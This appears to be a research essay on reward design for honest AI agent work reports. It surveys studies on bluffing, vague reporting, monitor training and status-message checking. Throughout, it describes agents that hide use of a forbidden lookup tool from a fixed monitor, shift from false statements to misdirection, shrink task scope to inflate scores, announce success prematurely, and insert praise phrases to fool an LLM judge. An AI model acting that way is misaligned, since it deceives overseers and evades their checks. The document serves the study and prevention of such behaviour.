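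In the ten collapsed models for two-level proofs, the probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The models had therefore kept the distinction, although their answers no longer reflected it. This supports describing their behavior as bluffing, but it doesn't show that they use this information when they answer or that they intend to mislead.

However, the probe's scores had shifted. With its original cutoff, it classified 55–98% of the puzzles whose goal doesn't follow as puzzles whose goal does, just as the models did. Anyone using such a probe to detect false claims during training would have to keep recalibrating it against puzzles with known answers.

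### Applying the threshold to work reports

No published experiment trains agents on work reports with this kind of reward, so applying the threshold to such reports is an inference. The existing experiments used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, trained them for at most a few hundred steps, and had them choose between two verdicts. A real report allows many more answers, including vague ones that avoid both verdicts. The experiments also withheld checks that would have caught every bluff, while an ordinary grader catches some. The exact ratios are therefore unlikely to hold for work reports, but the comparison between a sure reward and a gamble should still apply.

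Suppose an agent delivers code that passes the grader's tests but fails on an input they don't cover. The agent can report that everything works, or it can report the failure and include the input. The grader can check the failure report by running that input, but it can't refute the claim that everything works.

Under the basic reward from earlier, which subtracts λ for each contradicted claim, disclosing the fault can only hurt the agent. Both reports earn the same task reward, and the second also risks a penalty if the input turns out to work. To make disclosure worthwhile, the trainer has to add a bonus B for each confirmed failure, and on average it pays only if

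B > λ × (1 − p) / p

With λ = 0.2 and p = 0.735, the bonus must exceed about 0.07. An agent that can run its code before reporting should have a higher p than models that only read the program, so a smaller bonus would be enough. At p = 0.95, the bonus needs to be just over 0.01.

This works only if disclosure doesn't reduce the task reward. If the grader treats the confirmed failure as proof that the task failed and takes away a task reward of 1, the bonus has to exceed about 1.07. OpenAI's confession training avoided this problem by leaving the reward for the main answer unchanged when the model admitted a fault.

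*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest training result at a larger scale. It trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to competitive-programming problems. When the official tests rejected a program, the judge received a reward of only 0.05 for saying so and up to 1.00 if it also supplied a working counterexample. Its success rate at breaking faulty programs rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the judge learned to guess, because 85% of the training programs were faulty, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one.

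Unlike the reward for the code task in *Honesty Is a Race*, this reward checks "accepted" against the official tests, so a false "accepted" usually earns nothing. But the judge found faults that the tests missed. One program passed every test but ran 40 billion loop iterations on a legal input. When a training program has a fault like this, the judge earns 1.00 for "accepted" and about 1.10 for a working counterexample. Comparing only these two rewards, looking for a counterexample gives a higher expected reward only if the judge succeeds about nine times in ten.

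A trainer can also reduce the average reward for bluffing by checking some claims of success more thoroughly. If these checks expose 30% of bluffs and those bluffs get no reward, the average reward for a bluff falls to 0.7b, and r has to exceed only 0.95b when p is 0.735. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied which answers to check when models learn to cheat on weak tests. They could check about a third of the passing answers and started with groups in which few answers passed, because a successful cheat has the largest advantage there. On LeetCode programming problems, this nearly eliminated cheating, while checking groups in random order left cheating in 36–52% of answers.

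The result also depended on the reward for a caught cheat. The method worked when that reward was as far below the reward for an ordinary failure as the reward for a pass was above it. When a caught cheat received the same reward as an ordinary failure, targeting those groups was no better than choosing groups at random. A claim of success that a thorough check refutes should therefore receive a lower reward than an admission of failure.

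The ceiling matters for work reports too, because an agent that earns a bonus for failing cases may start to report faults in code that works. The trainer should include plenty of finished, correct work and measure false alarms on it separately.

An agent's reports on its own work create another problem, which doesn't arise when it judges someone else's program. An agent that finds a fault in its own code can usually fix it, but under this reward it would get a higher reward by leaving the fault in place and reporting it. It could even add faults to disclose them. A trainer could avoid this by giving the bonus only for faults in code the agent didn't write, such as code it reviews for another agent, and then testing whether the agent also becomes more honest about its own work.

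## How misreporting shifts toward vague or technically true statements

A mismatch penalty discourages false claims, and the easiest way for an agent to avoid them is to claim less. Suppose a report should state five facts: which files the agent changed, which tests it ran, how many passed, which version it tested and what remains undone. A faithful report gets all five right, an overstated one gets four right and one wrong, and a vague one, such as "I've made good progress on the parser", states none of them.

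The table scores the three reports with a penalty of 1 per false claim, then adds 0.2 for each required fact the report states correctly. The numbers in parentheses are the advantages if the three reports form one GRPO group.

| Report | Correct facts | False claims | Penalty only | Penalty plus credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 5 | 0 | 0 (+0.33) | 1.0 (+0.73) |
| Overstated | 4 | 1 | −1 (−0.67) | −0.2 (−0.47) |
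| Vague | 0 | 0 | 0 (+0.33) | 0 (−0.27) |

With the penalty alone, training reinforces the vague report exactly as much as the faithful one. The credit separates them.

Yang and colleagues included an over-hedged report in their proposed comparison because rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages agents to leave things out. In their missing-tooltip example, a faithful correction would still list the places the agent updated and flag the one it didn't. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but it would hide the work the agent did.

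The credit also determines how sure an agent has to be before a claim is worth making. If a claim has probability p of passing the check, stating it earns 0.2p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above about 83%. With no credit, any doubt makes silence the better choice. Even an honest agent's true claim can fall below the 83% threshold. In the earlier example of 200 slightly flaky tests, a single rerun has an 18% chance of contradicting a true claim that all of them passed. Making that claim would earn about −0.02 on average, so the agent would do slightly better by leaving it out.

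### Fewer false statements, but no more honesty

No published experiment trains agents on work reports with these rewards. The closest evidence comes from *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained three small models in settings where deception could increase the reward.

In one setting, the agent plays a professional whose private log records past misconduct. For example, an accountant has deliberately miscalculated a client's tax returns. The client, who doesn't know this, asks what went wrong, and a reward model scores the agent's answer. In some runs, a language model that stays fixed during training also monitors the agent. This monitor reads the log, the agent's reasoning and the answer, and the agent loses reward when the monitor judges the answer deceptive.

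Under this monitor, deception fell early in training and then rose sharply. Li and colleagues explain that the agent tries many phrasings, and once a deceptive one gets past the monitor, training reinforces it until it dominates.

GPT-5.6 Sol classified the answers. Fabrication means a materially false statement. Misdirection means presenting innocent causes as the main explanation, often while omitting or playing down what the agent did.

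| Model | Behavior | Before training | Fixed monitor | Adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Fabrication | 55.0% | 16.7% | 1.2% |
| | Misdirection | 97.8% | 97.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Fabrication | 32.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| | Misdirection | 86.2% | 95.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Fabrication | 58.4% | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| | Misdirection | 66.1% | 85.3% | 2.3% |

With the fixed monitor, false statements became much rarer in all three models, but misdirection didn't. The clearest case is the smaller Qwen model, whose overall deception rate was 80.9% before training and 80.0% after. A checker that penalized only false statements would have found almost nothing wrong with that model's answers after training.

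This shift doesn't happen under every fixed monitor. When Li and colleagues also tried a monitor that had to quote evidence for each accusation, the smaller Qwen model confessed in about 80% of cases, while the larger one made false statements in 96%.

In a second setting, SearchQA, a report can be accurate and still conceal something. The agent answers questions by searching the web and must cite its sources. It can also use a lookup tool that returns the correct answer, although according to the tool's documentation the agent isn't authorized to use it. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, and after ordinary reinforcement learning all three models used the tool on nearly every question.

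In one example, the agent used the forbidden tool but cited two search results that supported its answer, and nothing in its source statement was false. When Li and colleagues continued training the smaller Qwen model under the monitor that quotes evidence, the model still used the tool on 97.3% of questions, and the share on which it hid this rose from 7.4% to 48.5%. In the larger Qwen model, hidden use fell under both fixed monitors, so training under the monitor doesn't always increase concealment.

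### A monitor that learns along with the agent

Li and colleagues' remedy is to train the monitor too. Each round works like this:

1. The agent attempts some tasks and earns a task reward.
2. The monitor reads each full trajectory. It either reports no issue or makes an accusation, which must quote the agent's behavior, quote the evidence and explain in one sentence why the behavior is dishonest.
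3. A fixed verifier scores the monitor's output from −1 to 1. For an accusation, a program first checks that the quotations appear in the trajectory, then a language model decides whether they support the explanation.
4. The monitor trains on this score, so it loses reward for inventing an accusation or missing a real problem.
5. The agent trains on its task reward minus λ times the score. Negative scores count as zero here, so a bad accusation doesn't earn the agent a bonus.

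When task rewards lie between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues recommend a λ above 1, so that the penalty for deception always exceeds the reward it gains. A λ just above 1 ensures this only when the verifier gives an accusation the full score of 1. The verifier gives 0.5 to an accusation that is sound but imprecise, and λ must then be above 2.

They also prove how much verifier error the method can tolerate. Suppose a perfect verifier would give the monitor +c for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly reporting no issue and −c for anything else. Let ε be the largest difference between the actual verifier's expected score and the perfect verifier's score, across all trajectories and monitor outputs. If ε is less than c/2, correct outputs always have higher expected scores than incorrect ones.

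This holds because, without verifier error, a correct output would score at least c more than an incorrect one. Verifier error can lower the correct output's score by at most ε and raise the incorrect one's by at most ε, so the gap is still at least c − 2ε. For example, if c is 1 and ε is 0.4, a correct "no issue" scores at least −0.4 and an invented accusation scores at most −0.6. If ε is 0.6, those bounds become −0.6 and −0.4, so an invented accusation can score higher than a correct "no issue", and the monitor may learn to invent accusations.

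The theorem then shows that both players are honest at every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which the monitor's output is always its best option and the agent can't gain by changing its behavior. The result requires that some honest strategy is also the best at the real task and that the penalties exceed what the agent gains from deception. It doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is still an open problem in practice.

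They estimate ε at 0.176c for their full design. Without the program that checks quotations, the estimate rose to 1.013c, and the agent used the forbidden tool on 99.9% of questions. However, each estimate is twice the larger of the verifier's two average error rates, whereas the theorem concerns the verifier's worst error on any single case. Training pushes the agent toward the cases where the verifier is weak, so a low average error doesn't show that the condition holds.

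The adaptive monitor worked well. The table shows how often the agent succeeded without using a forbidden tool on SearchQA and on WebShop, a simulated store with two forbidden shopping aids. The fixed-monitor columns give results first for the monitor that only returns a verdict, then for the one that quotes evidence.

| Model | SearchQA, fixed monitors | SearchQA, adaptive | WebShop, fixed monitors | WebShop, adaptive |
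|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0%, 21.3% | 38.2% | 17.2%, 0.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.1%, 0.0% | 46.8% | 15.6%, 14.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.1%, 37.6% | 47.4% | 76.6%, 80.5% | 85.9% |

With the adaptive monitor, the agents almost never used the forbidden tools. The fixed monitors did nearly as well only on WebShop with the largest model, where the margins of error overlap. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter monitor supervised the 8-billion-parameter agent about equally well, although the verifier still had 8 billion parameters.

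Unlike a claim checker, this monitor can penalize an answer for what it leaves out. But its task was unusually easy, because the private log explicitly recorded the agent's misconduct and the tool documentation listed which tools were forbidden. The log of an ordinary coding task doesn't explicitly record that the agent skipped the hard part. Li and colleagues also didn't measure how much useful detail the honest answers contained.

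### Reports that are true of a narrower task

An agent can also make its report true by shrinking the task. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a test in which an agent has to reconcile orders with delivery records. The agent sees the share of in-scope orders it has marked complete as a score, and one of its tools can remove orders from the scope.

In two scripted runs, an agent had to reconcile six orders. In the first, it reconciled three and removed the other three. In the second, it recorded all six but got two quantities wrong and left out evidence for a third order. Both runs scored 100%, although the agent had correctly reconciled only half of the orders in each. The first run's report was literally true, while the second's overstated the agent's accuracy. A penalty for mismatches between the report and the environment state would therefore apply to the second run,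 where the agent made honest mistakes, but not to the first, where it manipulated the set of orders.

Kezendirane tells the two apart by replaying the recorded actions:

1. A program repeats every action in a fresh simulator and confirms that the results and the final state match the record.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the agent is about to remove an unfinished required order, or to mark an order complete with no valid evidence for it.
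3. It then undoes the effect of any such action on the final state and recalculates the score.

Restoring the removed orders lowers the first run's score from 100% to 50%, which shows that removing them inflated the score. The second run has nothing to undo, so its score stays at 100%. These labels describe what the agent did, not whether it took a shortcut deliberately or was confused.

Kezendirane also tested monitors that could read the log, using 60 unscripted runs by a small Llama model. A two-rule program caught all 14 attempts at manipulation, with one false alarm among 35 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9, also with one false alarm.

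Neither caught a variation that the rules didn't cover, in which the agent raised its score by completing extra orders nobody had asked for. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, even when its prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. Its explanations usually mentioned the extra work but didn't connect it to the score.

A simpler defense is for the grader to keep its own list of requirements, as in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*. A report that covers three of the six original orders is then missing half the required facts, even if everything in it is accurate.

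### Does training for accuracy make answers less informative?

More evidence comes from training models to answer factual questions. These models make claims about the world rather than about their own work, but their trainers face the same choice between penalizing errors and rewarding information.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to minimize its errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. Adding a reward for the number of claims relative to the original model's answer revealed a trade-off between detail and accuracy.

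In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five training methods and compared them on one base model. None was significantly better overall than the base model itself. One method, FAITH, reduced answers to a single word, even when the prompt asked for a biography. Its training examples are short reference answers, and its reward model accepts any answer that appears within the reference.

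Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. With those rewards, answering pays only if the model is more than two-thirds sure. The published KnowRL model declines most questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, yet its reported score rose from 2.0 to 5.7 because the metric leaves out the questions it declined. A trainer who tracks only the share of claims that are false could make the same mistake. (On prompts that called for long answers, KnowRL models had the opposite problem and wrote long, imprecise ones.)

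But a model can become more accurate without becoming less informative. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for saying "I don't know". The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered questions using retrieved documents.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
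|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Before training, the model got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong, so training with a neutral reward made it both more accurate and more informative. Without retrieved documents, its wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, but its correct answers also fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%. Being able to look things up seems to matter, which is encouraging for agents because they can usually check their work before reporting.

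*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that answers can become more accurate and more detailed at the same time. Its basic reward is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims plus one. One supported claim alone scores 0.5 and nine score 0.9, so the model gains by making more supported claims. The share of claims that were supported rose by 24.7 percentage points, and the number of supported claims rose too.

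But the extra facts weren't always relevant, and the answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in accuracy. When the reward put much more weight on detail, the model made 88% more factual claims than the original, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. Amatya and colleagues trained their own model with this method, though for only a tenth as long, and found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies.

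*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar padding in models rewarded for covering the points on a grading rubric. Their answers became more complete but also longer, with more unnecessary or incorrect content. On one set of medical questions, a new reward that also required each part of an answer to be correct and necessary raised the win rate against the original model from 10.6% to 68.0%, with similar coverage of the rubric.

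### Paying for specific facts

These results suggest rewarding each required fact once and giving no reward for other true statements. An agent then gains nothing by omitting required facts or adding trivial ones. These facts fit naturally into the required fields of a completion report, as long as the grader writes the list of fields. An entry such as "mostly passing" should count as missing, since no record could contradict it.

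The credit also has to come from records, not from how informative a report sounds. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team, describes how a model exploited an LLM judge that scored its predictions during training. The model simulates environments by predicting what a tool would return. It learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making its predictions more accurate. It also learned to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

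The Qwen team made three changes in response. Programs now check some predictions and supply about a tenth of the combined reward. The judge requires an exact match wherever content has only one correct value, so praise in that content earns no reward. The training software also separates the prediction from the model's reasoning, so the judge never reads the reasoning. The team doesn't report how much each change helped. For work reports, exact matching is the most useful of the three, because a field such as "tests passed" has only one correct value.

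### Treating silence as bad news

A trainer could also penalize the agent for leaving out a required fact. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study a similar idea in markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it or stay silent, but can't lie. If buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are average, every seller with better goods gains by proving it. The average among the silent sellers then drops, so the best of those disclose too, and this continues until only the worst sellers have any reason to stay silent.

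Suppose the five-fact reward subtracts s for each missing fact. If s is 0.2, the vague report scores −1 and the overstated report scores −0.2. This ranking seems backwards, since a user can ask for details after a vague report but may act on a false one. The vague report scores higher in this example only if s is below 0.04.

Penalizing silence also encourages guessing. Stating a fact beats silence in expected reward whenever its chance of being right is above (1 − s)/1.2, where s is the penalty for silence. A penalty of 0.2 lowers that threshold from 83% to 67%, and if silence is penalized as much as a false claim, even a wild guess has a higher expected reward. Wei and colleagues found that wrong answers rose from 19.4% to 26.9% when saying "I don't know" carried a penalty of 0.5.

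With GRPO, penalizing silence by s has the same effect as raising the credit for a true fact by s and lowering the penalty for a false one by s, because adding the same amount to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. A trainer can therefore keep the reward for silence at zero and set the credit and the penalty directly.

The economic argument also depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. An agent whose test command crashed can't determine how many tests would have passed and shouldn't have to guess, so the form should accept "not checked" as an answer. The grader can compare that answer with the log. It is true and earns the credit if no test run finished, but it is false if the log shows 48 passes. Because an agent could earn this credit without running any tests, the task reward has to depend on running them.

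Nobody has published a test of these remedies on work reports. A trainer could start with the three-report comparison, writing a faithful, an overstated and a vague report of the same finished work and checking that the reward ranks them correctly. During training, plotting the number of required facts each report includes alongside the number of contradicted claims would help. If both fall, the agent is probably learning to say less.

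## Checking status messages while the agent is still working

Agents also report on unfinished work, and users and other agents act on these reports. If a coding agent wrongly writes "all tests pass" halfway through a task, a second agent may merge the code a minute later, and a correct final report won't undo the merge. A checker therefore has to compare each message with the state of the environment when the agent sent it.

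### The same sentence at steps 20 and 40

Suppose the agent repairing the date parser sends the same message three times:

| Step | What happens | "All tests pass" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The agent runs the 48 tests, sees them all pass and tells the user | True |
| 30 | It edits the parser and breaks two tests | No message |
| 40 | It repeats the message without rerunning the tests | False |
| 50 | It reruns the tests, sees the failures and fixes them | No message |
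| 60 | It reruns the tests, sees them all pass and sends its final report | True |

A checker that looked only at the final state would mark all three messages as supported, including the false one. If the run had ended at step 40, it would have marked the message from step 20 as contradicted, even though that message was true when the agent sent it.

The training software can avoid both errors by storing a digest of the code with every message and every test run. At step 20, the message and a passing run have the same digest. At step 40, no passing run matches the current code, and rerunning the tests on a saved copy shows that the claim is false.

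If the edit at step 30 had been harmless, the message at step 40 would have been true by luck. It would have passed a check against the environment but failed a check against the agent's evidence. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the evidence standard to label 2,518 agent runs, counting a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. A mismatch penalty could be limited to messages that were false and for which the agent had no current evidence. This would spare an agent that ran the tests at step 34 and didn't know that another agent had broken them at step 35.

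Checking each message separately can still leave the user misinformed. Between steps 30 and 40, the user wrongly believes that the tests pass, although the agent has not yet sent a false message. A trainer who wants the agent to send a correction would have to add a reward for it.

### Rewarding an agent for acting on the evidence

In the closest training experiment, the agent states what it believes before every action. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups one at a time before answering. Each turn includes a belief line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4".

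The simulator implements the rules of the game, so it can compute the exact probability of each answer given what the agent has seen. For example, once the agent has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3, cups 2 and 4 are equally likely to be the answer.

The full reward has two terms. The action term compares the agent's action with the choices of a teacher, a program that plans ahead using the exact probabilities. It is based on the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take the same action. The belief term compares the belief line with the answers that the evidence still allows. Four possible turns at this point would score as follows:

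| Belief line | Action | Action term | Belief term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups 2, 4 | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| All cups | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | −2.64 | −2.64 |
| Cups 2, 4 | Answer "cup 4" | −7.42 | −0.07 | −7.49 |
| Cup 4 | Answer "cup 4" | −7.42 | −9.92 | −17.34 |

The guess scores −7.42 even if the cylinder is under cup 4, because the reward depends on the evidence, not the hidden answer. A judge with access to the answer would give the line "cup 4" full marks whenever the guess happened to be right, and would give the accurate line "cups 2, 4" only half marks.

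Most of the belief term depends on what the teacher would do if the line were accurate. Sin and colleagues give little weight to a standard score for probability estimates because an agent trained on that score alone would learn to hedge. The score penalizes wrongly ruling out an answer much more than leaving too many answers open.

Their main version uses only the action term, so the reward ignores the belief line, but training still updates the model on the line's text along with the action. They trained three small vision-language models on a set of games and tested them on new games of the same kinds, on visual puzzles called Pro-Worlds and on simulated kitchen tasks called RoboQuest. Average accuracy rose by 17.1 percentage points, while GRPO with only an outcome reward lowered it by 1.0. Asking the untrained models to write a belief line raised it by 3.8 points, and a method in which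 an LLM judge compared the agent's stated beliefs with the hidden truth raised it by 7.9.

The trained agents acted on their belief lines much more consistently. When the evidence was insufficient and the line still named several answers, the models answered anyway 3–68% of the time before training and 0.1–2.2% after.

But the lines did not become consistently more accurate, and an agent can act on a line that is false. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the share of lines that named exactly the right possibilities fell from 46.8% to 41.0% on the games and from 77.1% to 69.3% on Pro-Worlds. This is partly because trained agents keep going and reach later positions that untrained agents rarely see. At positions that both reached, the trained agents' lines were more accurate.

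### Adding the belief line to the reward

Sin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-4B with different parts of the reward. The three trained versions below all used the same number of training positions as each other, but fewer than the main run.

| Reward | Correct answers: games | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest | Exact belief lines: games | Pro-Worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% | 47% | 77% |
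| Action term | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% | 39% | 60% |
| Both terms | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% | 57% | 82% |
| Belief term | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

Sin and colleagues conclude that the action term is enough, because adding the belief term didn't make the answers more accurate. But the accuracy of the belief lines matters more for honest reporting, and the belief term improved it a lot. This is good evidence that a reward can make an agent's running statements more accurate, though the effect may depend on the model. For Qwen3.5-4B on the games, the share of exact lines was lower with the belief term (53%) than without it (60%).

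The belief term also made the agent act on its mistakes more often. On the games, when Qwen3-VL-4B's line named one answer but the evidence still allowed several, the agent answered immediately 95% of the time with both terms, compared with 44% with the action term alone.

The method is hard to apply to ordinary work. A belief line describes where a cylinder might be, not what the agent has done, and nobody can list every possible state of a software project with exact probabilities. For a narrow claim such as "all tests pass", the trainer can instead check the log to see whether the agent had current evidence.

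### Success reports that come too early

Other agents announce success before they have done anything useful. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in simulated houses on tasks such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. Each agent saw only the view in front of it and got no signal that an action had worked. It had to end each attempt with a report, which a program compared with the true state of the house.

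In the ten models analyzed in detail, 65–88% of false success reports came when the agent had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. Many premature reports should therefore be easy to refute, because the checker only has to compare the current state with the starting state.

Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the models misjudged the situation or just used the report to stop. Unlike an ordinary status message, the report ended the attempt, so these rates may not apply to messages sent while the agent is still working.

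Some agents instead reached the goal without reporting it. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 of 1,000 attempts, but in 201 of those it ran out of steps before sending a report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal about as often, and it followed this with a correct report in 37.1% of all attempts, compared with 17.4% for InternVL. A reward for status messages therefore has to encourage timely reports as well as discourage false ones.

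### Why consistent reasoning is not an honest message

A reward can also compare the agent's text with its next action. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent this way in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*. A program looks for cues in the agent's reasoning, such as an intention to type, click or go back, and compares them with the action that follows. The action scores 1 if it is fully consistent with the cues, 0 if it fully contradicts them, and about 0.5 if the reasoning has no checkable cues. This score makes up 15% of the reward, and the other 85% depends on whether the action matches a reference.

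Adding the consistency score to ordinary GRPO lowered the share of contradictory steps from 26.7% to 16.3%. Neutral steps also fell, from 1.6% to 1.0%, so the agent did not avoid contradictions by becoming vague. This is possibly because vague reasoning earns only half the credit of consistent reasoning, whereas a basic mismatch penalty scores an undetermined claim the same as a true one. The same rule produced both these figures and the reward, so they aren't independent evidence that the reasoning became more faithful.

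Task success rose from 76.8% to 78.3% on screens or instructions that Hu and colleagues had altered so that the agent should back out, but fell from 66.1% to 64.4% on ordinary steps. An agent can be perfectly consistent by announcing the wrong action and then taking it. With a reward for consistency alone and a different version of GRPO, success on ordinary steps was only 5.7%.

This reward scores the agent's reasoning by checking whether its action matches what it intended to do. It doesn't check whether the action worked or whether messages to users are true. In one example, the Install button for Microsoft Outlook was missing from the screen. An agent reasoned that it should click Install, then clicked where the button would normally be. The action matches the reasoning, but a message saying "Outlook is installing" would be false. A checker would have to look at the state of the phone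 to catch that.

Rewarding the reasoning text could also make it less useful for detecting deception, a risk that rewarding messages mostly avoids. If training rewards reasoning for looking consistent, a model could learn to write whatever satisfies the rule. This would weaken monitors that rely on the chain of thought, such as the one OpenAI uses to detect deception in GPT-5.

### Penalizing only the false message

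GRPO normally reinforces the false message at step 40 along with the repair if the attempt succeeds. Two AI developers have built ways to penalize one part of an attempt, but they use them for errors such as invalid tool calls, not false claims.

In training Intern-S2-Preview, Shanghai AI Laboratory assigns a weight between −1 and 1 to a message that contains an error. The software records which tokens the model wrote in each message and multiplies the advantage of those tokens by the weight, but only when the advantage is positive. Poolside instead applies its −0.05 penalty to the tokens of the faulty step, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

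The table applies both methods to status messages, assuming that a successful attempt has an advantage of +0.5, a failed one has −0.5, and Poolside's penalty adds directly to the advantage. The last column uses a larger penalty.

| Message | No message penalty | Weight of −1 | Subtract 0.05 | Subtract 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, successful attempt | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| False, successful attempt | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.45 | −0.10 |
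| True, failed attempt | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| False, failed attempt | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.55 | −1.10 |

The weight stops training from reinforcing a false message in a successful attempt, but it treats true and false messages in a failed attempt alike. Subtracting a penalty distinguishes true from false messages in both successful and failed attempts, but it prevents that reinforcement only if the penalty is larger than the successful attempt's advantage.

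Under both methods, training still discourages a true message if the attempt fails, such as "two tests still fail" when the agent never fixes those tests. Sin and colleagues' training avoids this problem because it samples several turns at the same point and compares them only with each other. It would compare an honest message with false messages about the same state, and a failure 20 steps later wouldn't count against the honest one.

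The penalty should apply only to the false sentence. If the agent makes a useful edit in the same turn, penalizing the whole turn discourages the edit too.

### The cost of checking every message

Rerunning the tests for every message would take a lot of machine time. The terminal tasks that Rahman and colleagues studied took 33 steps on average. If a batch of 64 attempts contained one claim per step, and each check took 30 seconds, the checks would take 17.6 hours of machine time. But the tests need to run only once for each version of the code. If the agent changed the code five times per attempt, each attempt would have six versions to test, and the total would fall to 3.2 hours. If the log already contains a complete test run on the same version, the grader can use that result instead.

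An LLM judge can be cheap; in one of Sin and colleagues' comparison runs, about 12,600 judge calls cost $9.80. Reliability is the larger problem. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in long runs. The best result was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use. Checking an explicit claim should be easier than searching a whole run for an unspecified mistake, but these results are still a reason to check claims with programs wherever possible.

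A small specialized checker may also help. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Scout, which located mistakes better than the much larger judges. Because most steps are correct, a checker that approves everything can look accurate. For runs that contained mistakes, part of Scout's reward was therefore its recall on correct steps multiplied by its recall on incorrect steps, which is zero if it approves everything. A checker for status messages would need similar protection, since most messages will probably be true.

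A trainer that can't check every message should start with those that trigger an action, such as an instruction for another agent to merge or deploy. Early messages are also worth checking because later work can build on an early error. In the software tasks, 40.4% of steps after a wrong step were wrong, compared with 3.0% after a correct step, though some of that difference must come from hard tasks that produce many mistakes.

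### Whether penalties make agents report less often

An agent can lower its expected penalty by sending fewer messages, just as it can by wording its final report vaguely. If each message has a 5% chance of being false and each false message carries a penalty of 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.33 for 33 messages and 0.01 for one.

No published experiment has penalized false status messages and counted how many messages of any kind the agent still sends. In a related study, Sin and colleagues' trained agents ended 19% of games without an answer, compared with 7% before training. Almost all of those games were MineSweeper, where the agents kept taking steps that revealed nothing new. The reward discouraged early answers, so the result shows that agents can become too reluctant to commit to an answer, but not that they would stop sending updates if false ones were penalized.

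Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off without any training. When they told the agents whether a target was too far away or a path was blocked, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its attempts that ended without a report rose by 8.5 points. Its successes with a correct report rose by only 0.9 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't show this trade-off. Its false reports fell by 9.2 points and its attempts without a report fell by 4.6, while its successes with a correct report rose by 13.

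The simplest remedy is to stop letting the agent choose when to report. Sin and colleagues require a belief line on every turn, and their belief term scores the uninformative line "all cups" much lower than the accurate one. For coding work, a trainer could require a message after every test run and before every handover to another agent, and treat a missing message like a missing field in a completion report. The agent should also be able to answer "not rerun since the edit at step 30", which at step 40 is the most accurate thing it can say about the tests.
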